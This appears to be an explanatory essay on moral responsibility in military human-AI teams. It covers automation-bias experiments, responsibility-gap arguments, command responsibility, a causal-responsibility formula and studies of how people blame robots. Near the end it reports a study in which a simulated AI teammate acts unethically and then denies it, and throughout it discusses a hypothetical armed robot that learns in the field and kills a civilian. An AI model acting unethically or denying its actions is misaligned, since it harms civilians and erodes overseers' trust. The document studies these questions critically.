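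The researchers list several limitations of their experiment: the same actors kept reappearing, the enemy was obviously hostile, and some trainees felt no urgency. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The researchers suggest that future experiments use more ambiguous scenes and an AI that is right about 80% of the time.

### Why the results differ

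The Australian labels were wrong as often as they were right, so ignoring them was sensible. An army would not knowingly buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A labelling system that was right 95% of the time might therefore have influenced the trainees much more, including when it was wrong.

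Labels are also easier to check than advice. A trainee could compare the word "rifle" with the object in the video. The SIEMA cadets could not check a recommendation about whose lives matter most in this way, because they already had all the facts. In the grid experiment, participants had 15 seconds to check a recommendation by multiplying probabilities by numbers of soldiers.

But ambiguity alone doesn't explain the difference. The camera confused most of the Australian trainees, and they still made little use of the labels. They seem to have been sure of what they saw, since their confidence stayed high even when they were wrong. People may need to feel uncertain before they turn to a machine, and they don't always feel uncertain when a scene is ambiguous.

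Cadets took part in all of these experiments, so a difference between soldiers and civilians can't explain why their results conflict. That difference may still affect how far the results apply to people who aren't cadets. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public.

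Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Nationality could also have contributed, because the comparison group came from nine countries. Even if training helps people identify targets, it may not keep them from being swayed in a dilemma. Half of the SIEMA cadets changed their answer after the first message, although they had been trained in ethical decisions.

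Experienced soldiers might respond differently, and only four of the 81 Australian trainees said they had been in combat. Veterans may be better at spotting a wrong label, but they may also have used a reliable system for so long that they no longer check it.

A single experiment could settle much of this. It would give some soldiers labels and others recommendations, and within each group the input would be right half the time for some soldiers and 95% of the time for the rest. Until someone runs it, the safest reading is that machine advice can change soldiers' moral choices, and that the Australian result doesn't show accurate labels are harmless.

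### Does relying on machines wear down moral skill?

These experiments measured changes within a few minutes. Moral deskilling, in which people who keep handing moral decisions to machines lose the ability to make them, would take longer. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues compare it to muscles wasting away without use. They add that a person who has lost the skill has no choice but to rely on the machine.

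Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, base their argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* on Aristotle. He held that good decisions require practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, and that people acquire good character by practice. Ringquist and Thompson point out that deferring to a machine is also practice. An officer who does it every day forms a habit of not deliberating, even if the machine decides better than the officer would have.

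This is plausible, but nobody in these studies has measured it. The nearest military evidence is the US Army briefing on the Patriot system, which reported that some officers' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. Moral skill is harder to test than aircraft tracking, because a moral dilemma often has no agreed answer. The SIEMA study doesn't test for this loss of skill either, although its cadets worked with their assistants for three months. The robot and human groups gave nearly identical answers before they received any advice, averaging 2.35 and 2.20, but both groups had an assistant, nobody tested them before the course, and a single dilemma can't measure moral skill.

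A proper test would compare officers who used an AI adviser for a year with similar officers who did not, then give both groups new cases to decide without help. Judges who did not know which group an officer belonged to could score whether the officer noticed the family in the building, considered a warning, or asked how good the intelligence was. The judges would not need to agree on the right decision. The argument also depends on soldiers practising such decisions often enough to lose a skill when they stop. Many probably don't practise that often, so the first remedy would be more training, with or without a machine.

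Supporters of machine advice reply that a well-designed adviser could make people think harder. Tossell and colleagues recommend that the adviser present competing values together, show the trade-offs, and ask the user to consider specific ethical guidelines before deciding. Such an adviser would have shown the cadets both arguments at once instead of pushing them one way and then the other. Researchers interviewed in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* want interfaces that help people reflect on consequences and make it harder for them to shift responsibility to the machine.

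The SIEMA results only weakly support this reply. Tossell and colleagues think the advice prompted additional reasoning, but the cadets wrote down their reasons because the survey required them to. In practice, people can click past a prompt to reflect without reflecting, especially when they are as rushed as the health professionals in the triage experiment.

A stronger safeguard would be to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The SIEMA study and the West Point experiment both did this to measure the machine's influence, but it would also make an officer deliberate. The officer could later see how often the advice had changed their mind and whether the changes were for the better. This takes time, so it suits a staff officer setting limits on civilian harm but not an operator with 43 seconds, who has to do most of their reflection in training.

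Ringquist and Thompson want officers to practise planning with and without AI, since a unit may lose access to it. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* adds that instructors should discuss each exercise with officers afterwards, and should assess their reasons rather than whether their decisions match the AI's. Assessing reasons seems right, because students who are graded on agreement with a machine learn to predict its answer.

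### What a simulator cannot show

Participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die. This limits the study of moral buffering in particular, because a person who has killed no one has little guilt to avoid. Real stakes might make operators check a recommendation more carefully, but they might equally make operators more eager to share the burden of the decision with a machine. Simulator experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that put real lives at risk to find out.

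Some researchers have got closer by using real pain. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, participants either chose freely whether to give a "victim" a painful shock or received orders about it. Giving a shock is more serious than clicking on a white square, but it is still far from killing, and the participants had no reason to fear the person they might hurt.

Simulations of drone warfare are probably more realistic than simulations of a patrol, because real drone operators also sit safely in front of a screen. But a real operator may watch the same house for days, see the bodies after the strike and come back for another shift. A vehicle crew on a real patrol could die if they hold fire. Short experiments don't include fatigue, grief or the loss of friends, all of which might change how much people rely on a machine.

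Evidence from actual wars involves real stakes, but the facts are in dispute. Israel's military used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. According to Ringquist and Thompson, by late 2023 officers were treating such systems' output as recommendations for lethal strikes within 20 seconds or less, with a reported error rate of 10%. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

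Even an exact record of review times would not show what those officers would have decided without the machine. An army could find out more by hiding the recommendation in some cases until the officer had entered a judgement, and then comparing the two. It could do this only when there was time, so the comparison would leave out the most hurried decisions.

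## Who is morally responsible for a team's harm

An officer who acts on a machine's bad advice may have a fair excuse, especially if there was no time to check it. The machine's builders may have one too, because they did not choose where the army would use it. If everyone has a good excuse, no one can fairly be blamed for a death that should not have happened. Philosophers disagree about whether such responsibility gaps occur and whether they are a reason to keep autonomous machines out of war.

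### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that keep learning while people use them. He starts from the normal case, in which an operator who follows the manual knows what the machine will do, and so controls it and is responsible for the results. If a construction fault makes the machine do something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is to blame.

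Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross and uses the record to choose its path. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, because the vehicle's choice depended on ground it had met only on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so its maker can't remove them all beforehand.

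Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
3. When such an act causes harm, it is therefore unfair to blame the makers or the operators.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because it is not a moral agent.
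5. So some harms have nobody who fairly bears the blame.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He adds that a war can be just only if someone justly bears responsibility for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon does something we would normally call a war crime, he considers holding the designers, the commander who ordered its use or the machine itself responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and its laws.

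Not everyone accepts the fourth premise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the objection that a robot's crime would leave no one to punish. An army can scrap or retrain a robot, but that looks more like repair than punishment, and a grieving family would have little reason to accept it. Replies that focus on the people around the machine are more promising.

### A death on the patrol

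Suppose the patrol's armed robot updates its recognition software from the crew's corrections. The crew spent a week in a district where fighters wrapped their rifles in cloth, and correctly marked several wrapped objects as weapons. Today the robot labels a civilian's bundle of firewood as a rifle, gives its warnings and fires. It was set to fire unless the operator vetoed the shot, and the operator was busy with another robot's detour.

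Everyone involved has an excuse. The operator had 33 seconds to judge the bundle but needed 40. The commander had read a test report in which the robot did well. The developer can say the software did not make this mistake when it was delivered, and the crew can say each of their corrections was accurate.

The strength of these excuses depends on how much a person must foresee to be blamed. Although nobody could have known that the robot would shoot this particular person, anyone involved could have known that a robot that learns from wrapped rifles might mistake another bundle for one. Similarly, a drunk driver can be blamed without knowing whom they will hit. Matthias dismisses this kind of point in a note, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't rule out errors. That is true, but blame doesn't require certainty. An officer who knows that a gun will shoot some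 harmless people, and fields it anyway, has accepted that risk on their behalf.

People can also deserve blame for harm they failed to foresee. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a chapter on civilian harm by human-AI teams, Devitt (2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent one never considers a harm that was probable. If the developer never considered what the robot might learn from a week of unusual corrections, failing to foresee the harm was negligent.

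So the second premise is weaker than it looks, but part of the argument still holds. A developer who skipped one test deserves less blame than a soldier who shoots a stranger without looking. If four people each took a small, nearly reasonable risk, their faults may not add up to a wrong as serious as the soldier's. They would be to blame, but for something less serious than the killing.

### The commander who deployed the machine

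Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for a subordinate's crimes if they had real control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) ask whether this doctrine could extend to machines. They find the idea sound in theory, since commanders still decide where, when and against whom a machine operates, but worry about applying it in practice.

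Their worry comes from psychology experiments by Caspar and colleagues, which suggest that a hierarchy weakens the sense of agency of both the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out. Yet commanders in a later experiment rated their own responsibility higher when they gave orders to a robot than to a person. Oimann and Salatino point out that we blame human commanders whether or not they feel responsible, so a weak sense of responsibility doesn't rule the doctrine out. It may still do harm, because a commander who doesn't feel responsible is less likely to ask hard questions before the patrol leaves.

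A bigger problem is whether the commander could have known of the danger. There are usually warnings about a violent soldier, such as complaints from villagers or an earlier incident. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a machine acting at its own speed may give a commander no warning before it does harm. The commander's responsibility therefore rests mostly on the decision to deploy. A commander who gave one operator four robots and a gun that fires by default is clearly to blame for the death in the side street. If the commander had required approval for every shot, but a falsified test report hid a fault that bypassed the approval step, whoever falsified the report would be to blame.

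### Many hands

Perhaps everyone involved shares the responsibility. Having many people behind a robot doesn't by itself make any of them less blameworthy. If two engineers each ignored the same warning, for example, each may be as blameworthy as if they had ignored it alone.

It can, however, produce decisions that no individual made. Suppose an attack may go ahead only if the target is military and the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and three officers vote on each condition separately. The first officer thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the target is military but the harm is excessive, and the third thinks the harm is proportionate but the target is civilian. Each condition gets two votes, so the attack goes ahead even though two of the officers believe it is wrong.

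*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a formal result by Braham and van Hees about decisions of this type. If a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap and never fragments responsibility (roughly, splits it so that different people answer for different parts of the outcome), it must be a dictatorship, with one person determining the decision. A robot team isn't a voting committee, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the patrol. But it suggests that an army has to accept responsibility gaps, fragmented responsibility or a dictatorship. Making one person answer for everything would be simple, but that person would need more knowledge and control than anyone on the patrol has. Fragmented responsibility seems better, if someone checks that the fragments cover the whole job.

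Having many people involved also makes it easier for each of them to evade responsibility. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm. If a staff officer lowers the robot's firing threshold after a week of losses and later says the software chose the target, there is no responsibility gap, because the officer is responsible but denies it. An inquiry can't tell agency laundering from a real responsibility gap unless the army records who changed each setting, when and why.

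### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal is that someone agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, which Oimann and Salatino call "blank check" liability. A commander might sign for a robot as an officer signs for ammunition, and then have to answer even for an error nobody could have foreseen.

Whether this works depends on what is missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and robot swarms, distinguishes four gaps. Applied to the patrol, they look like this:

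| Gap | What is missing | On the patrol | Would a promise in advance fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone acted reasonably and a civilian died | No |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to others | Nobody can say why the robot fired | Only if the signatory understands the robot and has its records |
| Public accountability | An explanation from the army to citizens | The army keeps its inquiry secret | Yes, if the promise covers publication |
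| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated to prevent harm | Everyone assumed that someone else was checking what the robot learned | Often, because a named person has a reason to check |

A signed promise to take responsibility for a robot team's harm can create duties to explain, apologise and pay compensation, but it can't make an innocent person guilty. If the army punished the signatory for an unforeseeable error, it would be treating someone who did nothing wrong as a wrongdoer just because they signed.

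The promise to accept responsibility also has to be free and informed. A lieutenant who signs on a superior's orders hasn't really accepted responsibility, and a signature from someone who can't judge the software does nothing to prevent further deaths. The person who signs should have access to the test results and the authority to refuse to deploy the robot.

### Limits set before launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) defends weapons that operate with the human off the loop. He argues that machines only carry out processes that people set up and don't decide anything themselves, so a person keeps control as long as the process extends that person's will. Someone who sets a thermostat, for example, controls the temperature without touching the heating again. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for firing, and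 the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks humans have to be in the policy loop but can leave the firing loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user therefore keeps it away from building sites, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. The user can also limit its range, set a time at which it switches itself off and require matching readings from several sensors. Even with these precautions, it might hit a bulldozer. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that a civilian may be inside. The soldier doesn't control everything that follows, but does control the grenade and remains responsible for throwing it.

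Wood attaches three conditions. Users must know what the weapon can't do, they must act in good faith, and the weapon must not learn in the field. The last condition excludes the case that worried Matthias, so their positions are closer than they seem. If an army wants to know who is responsible, it should not field a weapon like the patrol's robot, which changed what it classified as a rifle during the week.

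Even if the robot doesn't learn, limits work less well on the patrol than on a tank battlefield. There is no hour when only attackers use the side street, and no sensor detects hostile intent. The commander wants to stop attackers, but the nearest rule the robot can apply is something like "a person with a long object who keeps approaching after two warnings". That rule also covers the civilian with the firewood. Wood could answer that a commander who knows this and deploys the gun anyway controls it and is using it badly. That seems right, and it identifies a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the deployment was permissible. Wood says he isn't arguing for such weapons in general.

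He is more critical of software that recommends targets, which he calls "will-offloading", because people may start to defer to it and let it judge for them. On this view, an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is less responsible for a strike than a person who carefully set the limits of an unsupervised weapon a day earlier. This fits the experiments in which machine advice lowered cadets' ratings of their own responsibility. But a commander could also ask software to propose the area, hour and targeting rules, and accept them at a glance. The offloading would then happen before launch, so the responsibility of whoever sets the limits depends on whether that person worked them out or at least examined them.

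### Is the gap worse than in ordinary war?

Human soldiers also sometimes kill civilians without anyone being clearly to blame. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from harm that commanders foresee and accept as a military necessity, and from "systemic" harm that comes from an army's rules, procedures, training and stresses. Crawford argues that armies treat much of the systemic harm as accidental and blame much of the rest on a few bad soldiers.

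In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to the account Devitt cites, the US military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

If Sparrow's condition requires a responsible person for every death, it condemns nearly every war fought without robots. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons, so these weapons need no special prohibition. A ban could also lead to more deaths. Suppose human guards at a set of checkpoints wrongly kill ten people a year and robots would wrongly kill four. Even if we could blame a guard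 for each of the ten deaths and nobody for the four, the people who use those checkpoints would probably prefer the robots.

The comparison with ordinary war defeats Sparrow's argument for an absolute ban, at least in its strict form, but it doesn't excuse an army that adds to the deaths nobody answers for. Blame gives people a motive to prevent the next death, so if nobody answers for these four, more people may die. Also, an army doesn't choose to have a faulty shell, but it does choose to buy a weapon whose mistakes no one will answer for, and the identifiable people who make that choice can be at fault for it.

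### Too much blame on the nearest person

In practice, an inquiry may find someone to blame too easily. Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Devitt's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing its classification of her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and as "other" at 1.5 seconds, and it sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator was on her phone. By Devitt's account, the operator alone bore legal liability, and none fell on the people who had made decisions about the car's perception or safety systems.

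Uber had turned down safety settings because frequent alerts distracted its test drivers. The year before, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, removing the person assigned to watch for hazards, who would also have kept the driver talking. Researchers have known since the 1940s that people who monitor a screen for hours start to miss signals, so the company could have expected a lone operator's attention to wander.

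The operator was still at fault, because she could probably have braked if she had been watching the road. A person in a crumple zone can be at fault, but it is unjust to blame only her. If investigators found that the operator on the patrol had seven seconds too few, they would do better to ask who had assigned one person four robots and a street to watch than why the operator was not quicker. Devitt uses Kunduz as an example, but it is a less clear one because the personnel involved included a general as well as the aircrew.

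### Detached, burdened and injured operators

An operator may suffer from more than other people's blame. Devitt describes conscientious soldiers as "good apples" that an army "cooks" by placing them in systems that leave them little room to use their own judgement. Some become detached and stop feeling that the decisions are theirs. Others become "extreme moral witnesses", who see so much of their targets' lives on screen that they feel connected to the people they are about to kill.

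Some operators suffer moral injury, which is psychological harm from taking part in something that violates their moral beliefs. Devitt treats this as the opposite of detachment, since these operators may feel more responsibility than their part in the system warrants, while detached operators feel too little. In a 2019 air force study that Devitt cites, about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, which overlaps with moral injury but isn't the same thing, and most pilots had neither.

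Devitt suggests that AI could spread disturbing images across a team or limit how long each person watches them. This might protect operators, but it could also produce the detachment that Devitt fears. Someone also has to look at images of the aftermath, because they are sometimes the only evidence that a strike killed the wrong people. Spreading the images across a team seems safer than limiting viewing time, as long as one person still sees enough to recognise a mistake.

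Two other proposals are tools for use before deployment. The first adds questions to the "critical decision method", an interview technique in which researchers take people back through a decision step by step. The interviewer asks operators when they felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations, and whether they felt capable of making the decision. The second tool adapts an Australian workplace-safety scorecard for AI. One risk it lists is using a system outside its purpose. In Devitt's military example, surveillance software is designed to warn of civilians near a target, but a force uses it to target everyone who moves in the area.

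Devitt reports no trial of either tool with soldiers. The interviews also measure a feeling, and an operator can feel free while following every recommendation. They could still expose a bad arrangement before anyone dies because of it. If the operator, the commander and the developer's engineer each say after a rehearsal that someone else was responsible for the default setting, the army has found an active responsibility gap.

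### Calculating the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much an operator contributes to what a system does. They measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. Let $Y$ be the machine's recommendation and $Z$ the action that follows. For a system that recommends "attack" or "hold", the operator's share is

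$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the action, which measures how uncertain we are about it before we know the recommendation, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The operator's share is 0 if we can predict the action with certainty from the recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help us predict it at all.

Suppose the machine recommends attacking half the time. An operator who always agrees has a share of 0. An operator who overrides 10% of recommendations at random, equally often in each direction, still attacks half the time, so $H(Z) = 1$ bit. The remaining uncertainty is

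$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47,$$

which gives a share of 0.47. Random overriding has taken the operator from no causal responsibility to nearly half.

The table extends the example to other operators. It assumes that 10% of the machine's recommendations are wrong, spread evenly between "attack" and "hold".

| The operator | Share | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 10% |
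| Overrides 10% at random | 0.47 | 18% |
| Overrides exactly the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 0% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 90% |

The formula gives the same share of responsibility to the operator who catches every error and the one who overrides at random and nearly doubles the number of errors. It gives the maximum share to the operator who decides by tossing a coin. It counts whatever the machine's output doesn't predict, whether that comes from good judgement, carelessness or chance. Moral responsibility depends on how a person responds to reasons, such as the firewood visible in the video, and a person who overrides at random responds to none. That person may well deserve blame for treating a life carelessly, but this blame is unrelated to the 0.47.

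The score can also be too low. An operator who studies every image and agrees because the machine is right each time gets 0, even though they would have stopped a bad attack. An operator who approves everything while asleep also gets 0, and could cite that score as an excuse if an inquiry used it to assign blame.

Douer and Meyer avoid much of this in their own application by assuming a rational operator who has separate information and combines it with the machine's in the best way, so an override reflects something the operator has noticed. They measure each party's skill by its sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. In their example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and close to 0 once it is more than three times the operator's. The share rises again if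 the operator's values differ greatly from the designers', for instance because the operator regards civilian deaths as much worse.

Leaving aside time pressure, the human's share is the same whether they must approve an attack or can only veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that an army can keep a human in the loop who has almost no effect on the outcome, and that blaming this person would be unfair. The measure can help warn of such cases. If the share is near 0 during testing, the army should ask whether the operator is there to catch errors or to take the blame for them. To find out, it has to look at the errors themselves.

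Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in a laboratory. Its predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. These results support the model as a description of behaviour, but not as a measure of blame. The original formula also gives an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular death. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added measures for past events, including two for a single interaction. These also measure causal responsibility, so an inquiry would still have to ask what the operator knew and could have done.

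### Dividing the duties

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* calls for clear rules on what operators and designers each have to do to prevent, detect and remedy harm. Commanders and the state need such duties as well. No single reply to the gap argument supports all of them, but each supports some:

| Who | Main duties | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Measure how often the system mistakes civilians for targets in realistic conditions, report it plainly, and prevent unrecorded learning in the field | Nobody can predict each error, but the developer can foresee the kinds of error and measure their rates |
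| Commander | Decide whether to deploy, set limits of time, place and target, choose a safe default, and give operators a workload they can manage | The commander chooses to expose people to the risk, and limits are a commander's means of control after launch |
| Operator | Watch, question and stop the system where time allows, and report when it doesn't | Blame should extend only to what a person could know and control |
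| State | Pay for testing and training, keep records, investigate, publish findings and compensate victims | Institutions produce systemic harm, and a promise to answer for it can bind a state even when no individual is guilty |

The people with the most time to think should carry the most responsibility. The developer and the commander had weeks to consider the gun's default setting, while the operator had 33 seconds to overcome it. In a 2013 ruling on soldiers' safety, which Devitt quotes, the UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly that it is easier to find fault with decisions about training and equipment made before deployment than with decisions made in contact with the enemy.

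These duties must not become a way to pass the problem to someone else. A developer who reports a 2% error rate in an appendix hasn't met their duty if they know the commander will misread it, and a commander can't meet the duty to limit workload by telling the operator to try harder. As Blycha and colleagues note, states in the UN talks on conventional weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. That chain means little morally unless each person in it can refuse to pass the system on.

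Sometimes everyone will do all this and the robot will still kill the person with the firewood. Matthias says that society blames no one for ordinary accidents and shares the cost. The state should do the same here. It should tell the family what happened, compensate them, and withdraw the robot until someone understands the error. It should not look for a lieutenant to punish. If the army redeploys the robot before then, the next death will not be an accident in the same sense, and whoever approved the redeployment will be responsible for taking the risk.

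## How people blame and trust AI teammates

The family, the newspapers or the rest of the unit may blame the lieutenant for the death in the side street, even though the lieutenant deserves no punishment. Who deserves blame depends on what each person knew and could control. Psychologists study whom people actually blame, usually by giving readers a short story and asking for a rating. This research can help an army predict how soldiers and citizens will react to a robot's mistake, and some of the findings suggest that the reactions will be unfair.

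### A pilot, a drone and an AI face the same strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) describes three surveys that used a story about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, but cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent.

Many respondents did not think moral judgement applied to machines. Although the AI and the drone faced the same choice, 72% were comfortable judging the AI and only about half were comfortable judging the drone. Perhaps people think of an "AI" as having a mind and a "drone" as a vehicle. If so, an army could change how many people blame a system just by renaming it.

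Among those willing to judge, more than 80% said the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human or a machine. This figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it excludes everyone who refused to judge a machine, and some of them may think no machine should ever launch a missile. People can also think a drone should launch without wanting it to make that decision. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good.

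Readers blamed humans and machines differently, and the difference depended on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike. Malle and colleagues explain this by the chain of command. Readers see a human pilot as part of an organisation whose superiors have the authority to order a strike, which helps to justify the pilot's decision to launch. They extend this justification less readily to a machine. On this account, readers should blame a human pilot less than a machine for launching, but a pilot who cancels loses this justification.

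If the explanation is right, the public may accept the same order less readily when a commander replaces a gunner with a robot. But the commander's authority may explain readers' leniency towards the pilot without justifying it. A soldier should refuse an order to commit a war crime, so a superior's approval can't excuse every strike, and readers may be too lenient towards the pilot rather than too hard on the machine.

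### When the difference disappears

People sometimes judge humans and machines similarly. In the draft paper *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a story about a coal mine. Four miners are in a train without brakes that is heading for a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit and kill a single miner, and the collision will slow the train and save the four. Participants learned what the agent had done, said whether it was morally wrong, and rated the agent's blame from 0 to 100.

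An earlier experiment by the same research group used a similar story, but presented the single miner's death as a side effect of saving the others. In the new version, the collision with the miner slowed the train, so the agent used his death as a means of saving them.

| | Diverting was wrong | Not diverting was wrong | Blame for diverting | Blame for not diverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect, human | 49% | 15% | 60 | 12 |
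| Side effect, robot | 13% | 30% | 40 | 29 |
| Means, human and robot together | 36% | 16% | 41.6 | 21.5 |

In the side-effect version, people were much more likely to call diverting the train wrong when the human did it than when the robot did. In the version where the death was a means, Scheutz and Malle found no significant difference, but with only about 50 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. They also point out that the earlier story was ambiguous and that the new one emphasized saving lives more, so the distinction between means and side effect may not explain the change.

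In the earlier experiment, too, people's judgments of whether the robot acted wrongly did not match how much they blamed it. Fewer people called it wrong for the robot to divert the train than to leave it alone, but people blamed the robot more for diverting it. A survey with only one of these questions could therefore misrepresent what people think of a machine's decision.

The order of the stories mattered too. When people judged the repairman first, 14% said it was wrong of him not to divert the train, compared with 35% when they had just judged a robot in the same position. Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot's inaction may have made people expect more of the human. Investigators who watch a recording of a robot's decision before hearing from the operator might also come to expect more of the operator, without anyone noticing.

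### Perceived autonomy and the people near the robot

Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, review earlier research on whether people blame a robot more when it seems more autonomous. In one experiment they cite, Furlough and colleagues found that people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings, but blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as its human partner. In a study of failures in a game, however, Miyake and colleagues found that people attributed more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency, meaning less ability to reason and control their actions. These results may conflict less than they appear to, since a robot can work without supervision and still seem to have little agency.

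In war, how much people blame the operator matters more than how much they blame the robot. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. In some scenarios, a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed its military operator.

Operators can get less blame than before and still get too much, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the worry that they become a moral crumple zone. They are probably most at risk when they have a formal veto but no time to use it, since the public may think they were in control. The result also comes from people who read about the machine's autonomy in a survey. An army that wants to protect its procurement programme might describe the same accident differently.

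When people blame a robot, they may overlook the people who built or deployed it. Stedtler and Leventi discuss the philosopher Babushkina's view that blaming a robot is a form of scapegoating, because it redirects anger from those who caused the harm to something that can't answer for it. They reply that people blame robots instinctively, whether or not they should, so researchers need to find out who gets more of the blame and who gets less.

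Their own argument is about social identity, and it is philosophical, with no new experiment. If a robot breaks down next to a woman, people may expect her to help it, because they expect women to do caring work, and may blame her if she doesn't. A man in the same position might be praised for helping and not blamed for walking past. The evidence they cite is suggestive but mixed. One study found that women blamed a robot less than men did in a team task, while several others found that giving a robot a gender did not improve how people saw it.

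Rank might work in a similar way in a vehicle crew. If everyone expects the youngest soldier to free stuck robots and restart frozen cameras, that soldier may also get the blame when a camera is off at the wrong moment, even if nobody assigned the job. Nobody seems to have tested this extension of Stedtler and Leventi's argument, but a commander can easily guard against such blame by writing down who is responsible for each robot.

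Stedtler and Leventi note that victims may also be blamed when something goes wrong if they didn't behave in a way that suited the robot. The civilian with the firewood did not stop when ordered to over the loudspeaker, and a reader of the incident report could easily conclude that he brought his death on himself. Stedtler and Leventi also cite research showing that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame the victim. The same bias could lead investigators to think that the operator should have seen the mistake coming.

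### When the AI teammate does something unethical

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, gave three simulated missions to 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate. In each mission, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied it. Unethical behaviour significantly reduced people's trust in both the teammate and the whole team, and neither apologies nor denials restored it.

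Teams with unethical AI teammates scored no worse and finished sooner, so a commander who compared only scores and times would have preferred the unethical machines. The loss of trust might hurt performance later, for example if soldiers stopped using the system or watched it so closely that they neglected the street, but three simulated missions are too few to tell.

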